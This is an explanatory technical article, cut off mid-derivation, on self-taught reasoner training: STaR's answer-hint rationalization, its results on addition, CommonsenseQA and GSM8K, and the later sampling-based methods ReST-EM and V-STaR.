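# Rationalization in self-taught reasoners: what answer hints add, and why repeated self-training levels off

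## Training a language model on its own correct reasoning

A self-taught reasoner is a language model trained on reasoning that it wrote itself. The model attempts a large set of problems with known answers, a program discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and the developers train the model on the rest. They then repeat the cycle with the improved model. The name comes from the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (STaR), a method that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). When the model failed a problem, STaR also gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer.

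A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model with fixed parameters therefore defines a probability distribution over the texts it may write for a given problem. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Fine-tuning changes the distribution by adjusting the parameters of a model already trained on a large body of text so that a chosen set of examples becomes more probable.

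The training examples discussed here contain rationales, the written reasoning that a model produces before its final answer. Writing a rationale often helps a model answer correctly. On a five-option test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model that Zelikman and colleagues used, got 20.9% of the questions right when it had to answer immediately, about the same as guessing, and 36.6% when it reasoned first. People can write rationales for a model to learn from, but writing thousands of them is expensive. Few-shot prompting is cheaper. It places a few worked examples before the problem and changes no parameters, but it usually does worse than fine-tuning a model on a large set of answers without rationales. STaR was an attempt to turn a handful of worked examples into a large training set.

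### One round of the loop

The method starts with a set of problems that have answers but no reasoning. For CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the set was 9,741 training questions. Zelikman and colleagues put the same ten worked examples before each question, and GPT-J continued the pattern by generating a rationale and an answer. In one of the ten examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The rationale is that the answer should be a place where groceries sit before checkout, so the answer is the grocery cart.

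A program then compares the model's final answer with the one in the dataset and keeps the rationale if the two match, without checking the reasoning. This assumes that rationales that end in right answers are, on average, better than those that end in wrong ones. The assumption is safe for adding long numbers, because a mistake in the working nearly always makes the sum wrong. But on a multiple-choice question with five options, a random guess passes one time in five, and the rationale that came before it goes into the training data even if it makes no sense.

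The surviving texts, each made of a problem, a rationale and an answer, become the fine-tuning set. Ordinary fine-tuning then raises log π(y, r | x), the log-probability of the rationale r and answer y given the problem x. This notation comes from *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), which later used the same loop to train models that judge other models' answers.

To avoid overfitting, Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-J in every round instead of continuing to train the previous round's model. They used the previous round's model only to generate new training data. The first round took 40 training steps, and each later round took 20% more than the one before. They repeated the rounds until accuracy stopped rising.

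Without any hints, this loop brought GPT-J to 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, using rationales for only 69.7% of the training questions. The same model reached 60.0% when fine-tuned to give bare answers to the entire training set. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the loop scored 10.1%, against 5.8% for bare answers and 3.1% for few-shot prompting. These are the best results from each run, so they slightly overstate the method's performance, but the gaps are large. Repeating the loop helped the model progress to slightly harder problems. When it was trained on addition, its accuracy on sums of a given length stayed poor until it was good at sums one digit shorter, and then climbed.

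### Filtering as a gradient

Discarding wrong answers sounds like housekeeping, but it has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning. Start with the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The model first draws a rationale r and then an answer that depends on it. The dataset contains x and y but no r, so the rationale is a latent (unobserved) variable. The sum runs over every rationale the model could write. There are too many to enumerate, so any practical method has to sample.

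Now let the reward R be 1 if the sampled answer ŷ matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. The objective is the expected reward, added up over the problems i in the dataset:

J = Σ_i E[ R(ŷ_i) ]

The expectation of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is just the probability that it is 1, so J is the number of problems the model can expect to solve with one attempt at each. To increase J, training needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which J rises fastest. The answer check itself has no useful derivative. The way around this is an identity from calculus, ∇p = p · ∇log p. For a single problem, write the expectation as a sum over all texts (r, ŷ), differentiate it, and substitute:

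∇ Σ p(r, ŷ | x) · R(ŷ) = Σ R(ŷ) · ∇p(r, ŷ | x) = E[ R(ŷ) · ∇log p(r, ŷ | x) ]

The last expression is an average over the model's own samples, so we can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled text, we compute the direction that would make that text more probable, then multiply it by the reward. A correct attempt has R = 1 and contributes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. A wrong attempt has R = 0 and contributes nothing, which is equivalent to deleting its rationale from the training set. This is why, as Davis and Recht (2025) observe in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on the model's own outputs.

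STaR only approximates this gradient. It makes one attempt per problem by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. This reduces noise but leaves less likely lines of reasoning unexplored. STaR also takes many training steps on one batch of samples, and from the second round on, those samples come from a different model than the one being trained.

When a model makes M attempts at a problem, what training maximises depends on which attempts the gradient is averaged over. Averaging over all M attempts maximises the probability p of a correct answer. Davis and Recht show that averaging over only the correct attempts maximises something close to log p instead. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, when M is large the second rule multiplies the gradient by 100 for a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, and by 2 for one that it solves half the time. *Maximum Likelihood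 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this extra weight for hard problems. The two rules are the same for STaR, which makes a single attempt per problem. Under either rule, a problem with no correct attempts gets zero weight.

Filtering also discards what a model could learn from its failures. Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on its own correct verdicts and got 67.4% accuracy on test comparisons, no better than the 67.75% the model reached by reasoning aloud before fine-tuning. A variant trained on pairs that contrasted a rationale with a correct verdict and one with a wrong verdict reached 73.9%. However, judging is about the worst setting for a filter, because a judge picks between two answers and half of all blind guesses pass. The result is weaker evidence about mathematics, where lucky guesses are rarer.

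### From tree search to an answer key

The loop comes from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their system combined an apprentice, a neural network that proposed moves immediately, with an expert, a tree search that simulated thousands of continuations before choosing a move. In each round, the apprentice played against itself to produce positions, the expert chose moves in those positions, and a new apprentice was trained to imitate those choices. The new apprentice then guided the search, which made the expert stronger in the next round.

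In the second half of that cycle, the trained network guides the search, and this guided search beat plain search in 97% of games. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, used an independently developed version of the same algorithm.

STaR keeps the imitation but drops the search. The model imitates those of its own outputs that pass an answer check, which Zelikman and colleagues compare to feedback from a "fixed" expert. This takes little compute and needs no game tree. But Anthony and colleagues point out that the expert's lead over the apprentice limits how much one round can teach, and that search can find strong lines of play far from anything the apprentice would choose. An answer key can only select among rationales that the model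 has already written. A problem that the model solves three times in ten therefore yields training examples, while one that it never solves yields none.

Most current reasoning models learn through a closely related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant paradigm for training them after the initial text prediction. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and presents RLVR as a simplified form of methods such as STaR. In its recipe, the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, rather than from the usual learned model of human preferences. RLVR updates the model continually on fresh attempts and never goes back to the base model, the model as it was before this training. It also uses failures. *ReSyn* (2026) describes training as raising the probability of rewarded solutions and lowering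 that of incorrect ones. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, scores each attempt by its reward minus the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts in a group of eight succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

### Problems with no correct attempt

How often a model solves a problem depends on how many tries it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

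pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@8 of about 15% and a pass@64 of about 73%. In practice, the true success rate p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which used the measure for computer programs, therefore drew n = 200 attempts per problem and counted the c correct ones. It estimated pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average over its problems, which can hide a split between problems the model always solves and problems it never solves.

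The model learns nothing from problems of the second kind, where every attempt fails. In STaR, a problem that the model fails drops out of that round's training set. In GRPO, if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of zero, so all the weights are zero. Davis and Recht argue that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the algorithm will help. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, solved too few problems for the loop to start, even in arithmetic.

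Stronger models also leave some problems unsolved. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) sampled 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and found no correct solution for 147 of them, about 7%. They then trained the model on the full set for 1,200 steps of GRPO. At the end, it still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of the 147, and nearly all the progress on the others had come in the first 400 steps. Larger models leave fewer problems unsolved, but they don't solve them all. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 197 such problems, from a pool chosen for difficulty, for the larger Qwen3-8B after its RLVR training had stopped producing gains.

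A problem with no correct attempts may still be solvable. When Zhu and Han sampled the 147 problems again, before any training, about 2% of the new groups of eight contained a correct solution. This is consistent with the formula, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail 64 times in a row about 94% of the time. But until the model finds a correct solution, the problem contributes nothing to training. One option is to draw more samples. Zelikman and colleagues instead put the correct answer in the prompt, which they could do because STaR's datasets already included it for every problem.

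## Rationalization: supplying the correct answer after a failed attempt

STaR gives the model a second attempt at every problem it fails, this time with the correct answer in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization. If the second rationale ends in the correct answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, so during fine-tuning it looks like reasoning the model produced unaided. The step is meant to provide training examples from the hard problems that the basic loop drops. In the 2022 tests on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, a far weaker model than current ones, the hint made a large difference on addition problems, a modest one on everyday knowledge and almost none on word problems.

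### The algorithm line by line

The full method takes a base model M and a dataset of problems x_i with answers y_i. In this condensed pseudocode, a hat marks text the model generated, and "rat" marks attempts made with a hint.

```
1  M_0 ← M
2  for each round n = 1, ..., N:
3     (r̂_i, ŷ_i) ← M_(n−1)( x_i )
4     (r̂_i^rat, ŷ_i^rat) ← M_(n−1)( add_hint(x_i, y_i) )
5     D_n     ← all (x_i, r̂_i, y_i) with ŷ_i = y_i
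6     D_n^rat ← all (x_i, r̂_i^rat, y_i) with ŷ_i ≠ y_i and ŷ_i^rat = y_i
7     M_n ← train( M, D_n ∪ D_n^rat )
```

Line 1 copies the base model, which therefore generates the data for the first round. In line 3, the current model attempts every problem once by greedy decoding and writes a rationale and an answer. In line 4, it tries again after a function called add_hint has written the answer into the prompt. For CommonsenseQA, the function puts a mark after the right option. In the question about where you put your grapes before checking out, the options become:

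```
(a) mouth
(b) grocery cart (CORRECT)
(c) super market
(d) fruit basket
(e) fruit market
```

The worked examples before the question mark the correct option in the same way, so the model can follow their pattern of ending each rationale at the marked option. For addition problems, the hint is instead the sum, and for GSM8K it is the final number, in parentheses after the question. Zelikman and colleagues warn that the question and answer alone don't determine how to write the hint, and that for some tasks it may be hard to find a way.

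Line 5 is the filter from the basic loop. Line 6 keeps a hinted rationale only if the first attempt was wrong and the second ended in the correct answer, so each problem contributes at most one example per round. As written, line 4 retries every problem, but line 6 discards the retries of problems the model had already solved, so only the failures need a second attempt.

Hinted attempts still need to be checked, because GPT-J often gave a wrong answer even when the prompt contained the correct one. The final CommonsenseQA model trained on rationales for 86.7% of the training questions, with 78.2% coming from first attempts and 8.5% from hinted attempts. Both attempts failed on the remaining 13.3%, about 1,300 questions. In that round, the hint led to a correct answer on only about two in five of the questions that GPT-J had first got wrong.

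Line 6 also removes the hint, so the stored example contains x_i rather than add_hint(x_i, y_i). If the hint stayed in, the model would learn to explain marked answers, but answers aren't marked at test time. Removing the hint creates a mismatch, because a model wrote the rationale with the answer in its prompt, and fine-tuning then raises the probability that a model writes the same text without the answer. Zelikman and colleagues describe the hinted model as a proposal distribution, a substitute source of samples for the distribution they want to improve.

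Because the training examples contain no hints, a fine-tuned model can also become worse at using them. When Zelikman and colleagues dropped the worked examples from the prompt after the first round, GPT-J gradually became worse at rationalization, so they kept the worked examples in most experiments. They also tried leaving the hint in some of the training examples, but the model then learned to give the hinted answer regardless of its rationale.

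Line 7 trains the original M on both sets together, so a poor rationale from round 3 does not directly affect the parameters of the round 5 model. It can still affect them indirectly, because the round 3 model generates the data for round 4. Training on hinted questions also complicates the count of problems that the model solved "by itself". If a question enters the training set through a hint in one round, the next round's first attempt comes from a model that has just trained on that question and its answer. That model may succeed without a hint, which moves the question from the hinted set to the unhinted one. Only accuracy on questions outside the training set can show whether the model learned anything that applies to new questions.

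*EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on whether models can recognise what they don't know, still uses STaR as its primary iterative baseline and includes the hint step in its description of the method. It adds that this kind of training often makes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, much worse.

### Adding 58 and 67

Addition shows most clearly what a hint contributes, because every part of the reasoning is either right or wrong. The prompt gives the problem with spaces between the digits, followed by the word "Target". The model then has to write a scratchpad, a fixed layout for column addition, and put the answer below it. For 58 + 67, the format that Zelikman and colleagues used gives this scratchpad:

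```
5 8 + 6 7 , C: 0
5 + 6 , 5 C: 1
, 2 5 C: 1
1 2 5
```

The model copies the problem onto the first line and sets the carry, C, to zero. For the second line, it adds the last column, 8 + 7 = 15, writes 5 after the comma, carries 1, and copies the next pair of digits, 5 + 6. For the third line, it computes 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, puts the 2 in front of the 5, and carries 1 again. No columns remain, so it puts the last carry at the front, giving 125.

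Most of this is copying. The model has to work out only four digits: the 5, the first carry, the 2 and the second carry. When the hint, 1 2 5, is added after "Target", the prompt contains the 5, the 2 and the second carry, which is the leading 1. The first carry is missing, but it follows from the hint. Without a carry, 5 + 6 = 11 would put a 1 in the middle of the answer. The middle digit is 2, so the carry must have been 1.

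The same holds for longer sums. To add two n-digit numbers, the model must write 2n new digits, n for the result and n for the carries. The hint gives all n result digits and the final carry, which is 1 if the answer has an extra leading digit and 0 otherwise. That leaves n − 1 carries, each 0 or 1. For five-digit numbers, the model can copy six of the ten digits from the hint into the right places and work out the other four by comparing each column with the answer.

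But the hint also weakens the filter. Suppose the model writes 0 for the first carry. Without a hint, it would then compute 5 + 6 = 11 and answer 115, which the program rejects. With a hint, it can make the same mistake, copy the remaining digits from the prompt and answer 125. The program accepts this scratchpad, and the model then trains on a wrong carry. Zelikman and colleagues report that a faulty scratchpad was extremely likely to lead to a wrong answer on the first attempt, but less likely to when the model had a hint.

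### Results on addition

The addition data contained 50,000 random sums, spread evenly over lengths from one to five digits. Each round drew 10,000 of them, and the prompt included ten worked scratchpads for sums of the same length. Even with these examples, GPT-J's accuracy before training was under 1% on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. Without hints, the first round therefore had little to train on except one-digit sums, which explains why the model progressed slowly from one length to the next.

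Hints made usable scratchpads for longer sums available from the start. After one round of training, GPT-J solved 32% of two-digit sums with no hint in the prompt. It then learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, though not equally well. Because GPT-J could hardly solve any of these problems before, this is the strongest evidence in the 2022 experiments that training on hinted reasoning can improve a model's unaided performance.

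The two runs also differed in how long they trained. With hints, Zelikman and colleagues started with 300 training steps instead of the usual 40 and added 20 in each round. They couldn't train this long without hints, because the model overfitted to one-digit addition. Some of the jump to 32% may come from the longer training, although the hinted examples made that training possible.

After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy over all five lengths. A GPT-J trained for 5,000 steps to write the sum directly reached 76.3%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hint, because the direct model also used no scratchpad and trained on a fixed set of 10,000 examples, while STaR drew from 50,000. The paper doesn't report overall accuracy for the run without hints, so the evidence for the hint is about learning speed rather than final accuracy.

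Zelikman and colleagues also continued the hinted run with longer sums, which they added shortly before the twentieth round while keeping the number of examples per round fixed. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on. It must have learned something about the procedure, since it could not have memorised sums of that length. However, training became less stable, for reasons they could not identify. They ran this experiment only with hints, so a model that had reached the same level without hints might have done just as well.

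### Results on everyday knowledge

Adding answer hints to self-training raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, or about 45 more correct answers on the 1,221 held-out questions in the development set. This brought it almost level with GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model, scored 55.6% when it reasoned from worked examples without fine-tuning, and people score 89%.

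Hints could add less here than in addition, because the basic loop already covered 69.7% of the training set. With hints, coverage rose to 86.7%. Half of that increase came from hinted rationales and half from first attempts, which solved more questions than in the run without hints. Some of those questions had probably entered through a hint in an earlier round. The run with hints therefore trained on a quarter more questions and on a different kind of rationale, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

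The size of the gain also depends on another choice in the recipe. Zelikman and colleagues found that it helps to leave the worked examples in front of each problem during fine-tuning, and not only while generating data. They ran all four combinations:

| Accuracy on CommonsenseQA | Without hints | With hints | Gain from hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples during fine-tuning | 60.9% | 69.9% | 9.0 points |
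| Worked examples during fine-tuning | 68.8% | 72.5% | 3.7 points |

Hints help more than twice as much in the weaker setup. Worked examples without hints do nearly as well as hints without worked examples, so the two seem to make up for some of the same weaknesses.

The hint step also receives only questions the model got wrong, and sometimes the dataset is at fault. Zelikman and colleagues note that CommonsenseQA contains many typos and ambiguous questions. One asks where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The options include both an airport and a train station, and the train station is marked correct. A model could sensibly pick the airport, but the hint step would then prompt it to argue for the train station and, if it complied, train it on that argument.

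The paper's small human evaluation used a model trained without hints, so it can't show whether hinted rationales are good training material. Twenty crowdworkers compared explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the one from before training.

### Results on word problems

On GSM8K, the loop scored 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, a difference of about eight problems on the 1,319-problem test set. The choice of test problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.6-point gain. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that rationalization did not substantially improve performance on this task.

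Even this small gain may come from extra training rather than from the hints. The run without hints reached its result after 36 rounds, and the run with hints needed ten more. Zelikman and colleagues lengthened the rounds until the thirtieth, after which each took 7,912 training steps. A fair test would have given the run without hints the same ten extra rounds, but the paper reports no such test.

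The composition of the training data raises further doubt about how much the hints helped. The unhinted run had rationales for 25.0% of the 7,473 training problems, and the hinted run had them for 28.7%. Hints supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the problems, or fewer than 40. Most of the additional data therefore came from successful first attempts, as one would expect if the gain came from the extra training rounds. These figures come from the preprint. The same conclusion follows from the corrected figures in the conference version, where Zelikman and colleagues report twelve extra rounds instead of ten and 1.2% from hints instead of 0.5%, with the same accuracy.

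The hint hardly ever worked on these problems. In the final round, GPT-J failed more than 70% of the training problems on its first attempt. With the answer in the prompt, it still failed at least 98% of those. It could have passed the filter each time by writing any calculation and then copying the number from the prompt. Presumably it followed its own arithmetic to a different number.

### Why the hint helped most in addition

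The three tasks differ in how much the model could already do, and in how many examples the hint added:

| | Addition | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with worked examples | under 1% on two-digit sums | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on bare answers | 76.3% | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | learns one length at a time | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 89.5% | 72.5% | 10.7% |
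| Training problems supplied by hints | no figure given | 8.5% | 0.5% (1.2% in the conference version) |

A high failure rate gives hints more room to help, but the model must also be able to turn the correct answer into a rationale. Between addition and CommonsenseQA, hints helped more on the task where the model failed more often. On GSM8K, however, they helped little, even though GPT-J failed almost every problem at first.

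How easily a model can produce a rationale from the correct answer depends on how much of the reasoning the answer contains. In an addition problem, the digits of the answer are themselves the intermediate results. The answer to a word problem contains much less of the reasoning. One of the GSM8K examples that Zelikman and colleagues put in their prompt asks what Tina earns in five ten-hour days at $18 an hour, with time and a half after eight hours. The solution computes her normal pay per day, her overtime hours, half her hourly wage, her overtime rate, her normal pay for the week, her overtime pay per day, her overtime pay for the week, and finally the sum of the two weekly amounts, $990. The hint gives only the last of these eight results. Knowing that the answer is 990 barely helps a model that can't set up the problem.

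CommonsenseQA lies in between. Its rationales are only two or three sentences long, and the hint shows the model which fact to look for. For example, GPT-J failed a question about how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. With "bark" marked as correct, it wrote that dogs bark to communicate with each other. The model had evidently learned this fact from its original training data and only needed the hint to find it, whereas no stored fact would have helped with the problem about Tina's wages.

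The tasks also differ in how much a successful rationale helps with other problems. One procedure covers every addition problem, so a correct scratchpad for one sum is practice for all the others. A rationale for a commonsense question may rely on a fact, such as that dogs bark, that helps with few other questions. This probably explains part of the difference in results, though the experiments didn't test it.

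Zelikman and colleagues suggest that rationalization also helps by strengthening the training signal. The model already assigns high probability to its own greedy outputs, so fine-tuning on them changes the parameters relatively little. It assigns lower probability to a hinted rationale when the hint is removed, so training on that rationale gives a stronger gradient, at least in the first round. If so, the effect should be largest in addition, where the model produced almost no correct scratchpads for longer sums without hints. They add that the effect is difficult to measure directly because each round starts again from the base model.

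No experiment has tested these explanations by varying one factor at a time. A direct test would be easy to design for addition, by revealing only some of the answer's digits and measuring how fast the model learns. Zelikman and colleagues left the comparison of different kinds of hints to future work. Based on their figures, I would put most weight on how much of the reasoning can be inferred from the answer, because that factor best distinguishes GSM8K from addition.

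### Limits that the hint does not remove

Zelikman and colleagues note that the loop starts only if the base model performs better than chance when given worked examples, which ruled out GPT-2. A hint doesn't obviously lower this threshold, because the model still has to write a scratchpad in the right format and reproduce the answer. The GSM8K results show how often a model can fail to do this even when given the answer. Zelikman and colleagues also caution that results on GPT-J might not carry over to larger models.

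The opposite problem arises when lucky guesses add many poor rationales to the training set, as can happen when questions have only two options. Hints don't solve this, because a model that can see the answer doesn't need to guess. Zelikman and colleagues had no method for filtering out bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and called this an open problem.

The STaR paper also warns about bias. STaR reinforces whatever reasoning leads to the answers in the dataset, so if a prejudice helps to predict those answers, training will strengthen it. The paper argues that rationalization makes this worse because it can draw out biased answers that the model would not have reached unaided. The few examples checked were encouraging. For instance, when asked where a woman might store her sunglasses, the model reasoned about sunglasses and ignored her sex. But the paper calls this result preliminary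 and calls for a much more comprehensive study.

Instead of using hints, a model can also get more correct rationales by making more attempts at each problem. Zelikman and colleagues tried this by sampling more randomly, but the resulting models were worse than those trained in the loop without hints. They also noted that ten samples take about ten times as long to generate as one.

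## ReST-EM and V-STaR: repeated sampling in place of the answer hint

Despite the poor results that Zelikman and colleagues got from random sampling, two later methods dropped the answer hint and relied on extra samples to solve hard problems. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST-EM, which samples 32 or 64 attempts at each problem and trains the model on correct ones. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also used the wrong attempts, to train a second model that picks one solution out of many at test time.

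In a table by Singh and colleagues comparing four methods, STaR is the only one that uses rationalization and the only one that does not sample at random. In the pseudocode for V-STaR, the step that generates solutions takes a model, a list of problems and a number of attempts. A program then uses the correct answers to label each attempt as right or wrong.

V-STaR still learns from human solutions. Its training set initially contains the dataset's reference solutions, which are complete worked solutions, so even a problem that the model always fails contributes one example. ReST-EM does not use human solutions as training targets and only includes a few as worked examples in the prompt. V-STaR's prompts for programming problems also list some tests that the program must pass, for example that a function should return (4, 5) for two given lists of numbers. These tests give the model correct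 outputs but don't show how to compute them.

### ReST-EM as expectation-maximization

The "EM" in the name stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is unobserved. Here the unobserved part is the solution. Let s be a complete solution, meaning the rationale and answer together, and let R(x, s) be its reward, 1 or 0 as before. The model's chance of solving x in one attempt is then

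P(x) = Σ_s π(s | x) · R(x, s)

Training should raise log P(x), added up over the problems. The sum over solutions is again too long to compute, so expectation-maximization works with a lower bound instead. Take any distribution q that gives some probability to every correct solution the model could write and none to wrong ones. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

log P(x) = log Σ_s q(s) · [ π(s | x) · R(x, s) / q(s) ]

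The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log P(x) ≥ Σ_s q(s) · log [ π(s | x) · R(x, s) / q(s) ]

The method raises this bound in two alternating steps. The E-step keeps the model fixed at its old parameters and looks for the q that makes the bound as high as possible. The solution is

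q(s) = π_old(s | x) · R(x, s) / P_old(x)

With this choice, the expression in square brackets equals P_old(x) for every correct solution, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and no other q gives a tighter bound. This q is the model's distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the remaining probabilities scaled to sum to one. To draw from it, a program only has to sample from the model and discard the wrong solutions.

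The M-step keeps q fixed and updates the model's parameters. The only part of the bound that depends on them is Σ_s q(s) · log π(s | x), and raising that sum is ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. The loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning therefore follows from expectation-maximization, a general statistical method.

Suppose a model writes one correct solution to a problem 3% of the time, another correct solution 1% of the time, and something wrong the other 96%. The E-step gives the two correct solutions weights of 75% and 25%, which keeps their three-to-one ratio, and gives no weight to any correct solution the model would never write. If the M-step could reproduce q exactly, the model would solve this problem every time after one round. Real training falls short because a finite sample misses rare solutions and one set of parameters has to fit all the problems.

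In the exact version, neither step can lower the bound, so P cannot get worse overall on the training problems from one round to the next. This guarantee does not cover new problems or a version that estimates q from a few dozen samples.

The practical method also departs from the derivation in how it weights problems. The exact E-step divides by P_old(x), which gives every problem the same total weight however rarely the model solves it. Singh and colleagues omit this division, so a problem counts in proportion to the number of correct solutions found. With 32 attempts, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 examples, and one it solves 3% of the time yields about one. To avoid overfitting to easy problems, they keep at most ten solutions per problem. This cap reduces the imbalance from 29:1 to 10:1, which also brings the method closer to the objective in the derivation.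 Davis and Recht's distinction between averaging over all attempts and averaging over the correct ones concerns the same weighting.

Like STaR, ReST-EM generates a whole dataset with a fixed model before training. This makes it easier to run on very large models than reinforcement learning that keeps sampling as the model changes.

### What ReST-EM achieved with PaLM 2

Singh and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2, a family of Google language models from 2023. They used two datasets whose solutions can be checked automatically: MATH, with 7,500 competition problems for training, and the introductory part of APPS, with 2,342 programming problems. A round on MATH sampled 32 solutions per problem, about 240,000 in total, and a round on APPS sampled 64 programs per problem, about 150,000 in total. Because the sampling is random, it can produce correct solutions that a single greedy attempt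 would miss.

Singh and colleagues sampled each token from the 40 most probable ones at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and values below 1 favour the more probable tokens. For fine-tuning, the input was the question preceded by a few worked examples, and the target was the model's own solution. Like STaR, ReST-EM restarted from the base model in every round, whereas its predecessor ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) continued from the previous round's model. They compared the two policies on programming and found similar results on APPS, but restarting gave much better results on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

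On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.94 percentage points for PaLM 2-S and by 6.34 for the larger PaLM 2-L, which reached 41.9%. On APPS, it rose by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S*, a small model for code, and by 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more, but the evidence is weak, since the gains differ by only 0.4 points on MATH and 0.8 on APPS. In another experiment, accuracy fell slightly when they trained on 4,000 questions instead of 2,000. They suspected random variation between runs but lacked the resources to repeat them.

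Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human ones. Part of the reason could be quantity, because the model supplied up to ten solutions per problem and the dataset only one. To control for this, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had produced at least one correct solution. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human solution per question, and another on one randomly chosen model solution per question. The copy trained on model solutions still did better. Using several solutions per question and several rounds improved the result further.

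Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it already writes. But in a follow-up experiment, PaLM 2-S also learned more from solutions by PaLM 2-L than from human ones, so the solutions did not have to be its own and may only have needed to resemble a similar model's output. When PaLM 2-S trained on several solutions per question from the larger model, it did better than with ReST-EM on its own solutions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the larger model having solved more of the questions.

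The comparison with human solutions covers only problems that the model could solve. The model found no correct solution to about 2,500 of the 7,500 training problems, so these contributed nothing to ReST-EM. STaR would have applied its hint to these problems, but Singh and colleagues chose not to, because in preliminary experiments hints had produced many more false positives, solutions with a correct answer but wrong reasoning. They also sorted problems by how often the base model solved them. Accuracy improved at every level of difficulty, but most on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and less on those it solved less often.

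PaLM 2-L could also do better without any training if it made more attempts at test time. Majority voting, which samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer, brought the untrained model to 44.02% on MATH with 64 samples, compared with 41.9% for the trained model with a single attempt. Training and voting together reached 48.82%. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that ReST-EM may not close the gap between what a model gets right in one attempt and what it gets right at least once in many. V-STaR addressed that gap by training a model to recognise correct solutions.

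### Training a verifier on right and wrong solutions

V-STaR trains a generator, which writes solutions as in the earlier methods, and a verifier, which should score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. At test time, the generator writes many candidates and the system returns the one with the highest score.

V-STaR keeps separate training sets for its generator and its verifier. A program checks every solution the generator writes. Correct solutions go into the generator's set, and all solutions go into the verifier's set, labeled as correct or incorrect. Both sets also include the reference solutions, which count as correct. At the start of each round, Hosseini and colleagues fine-tune the base model on all of the generator's set, and the resulting generator then adds new solutions to both sets. Unlike ReST-EM, which builds a new dataset each round, V-STaR keeps the solutions from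 all earlier rounds. The verifier's set therefore collects mistakes from increasingly good generators, and these mistakes are harder to tell apart from correct solutions.

In one problem from the data, Andy walks 50 metres from his house to school, later returns to the house, and then goes on to the market, walking 140 metres in total. The task is to find how far the market is from the house. One generated solution subtracts both trips between house and school and correctly gets 40 metres. Another subtracts only one of them and gets 90. A method that keeps only correct solutions would discard the second one, but for a verifier it is a useful example of a plausible mistake.

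The verifier learns from such pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). Researchers developed DPO to train language models on pairs of responses in which people prefer one to the other. Here a correct solution s⁺ takes the place of the preferred response and a wrong solution s⁻ to the same problem takes the place of the rejected one. The verifier V starts as a copy of a model G that Hosseini and colleagues had fine-tuned on the reference solutions. During training, each solution gets the score

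score(s) = β · log [ V(s | x) / G(s | x) ]

and training reduces the loss

−log σ( score(s⁺) − score(s⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

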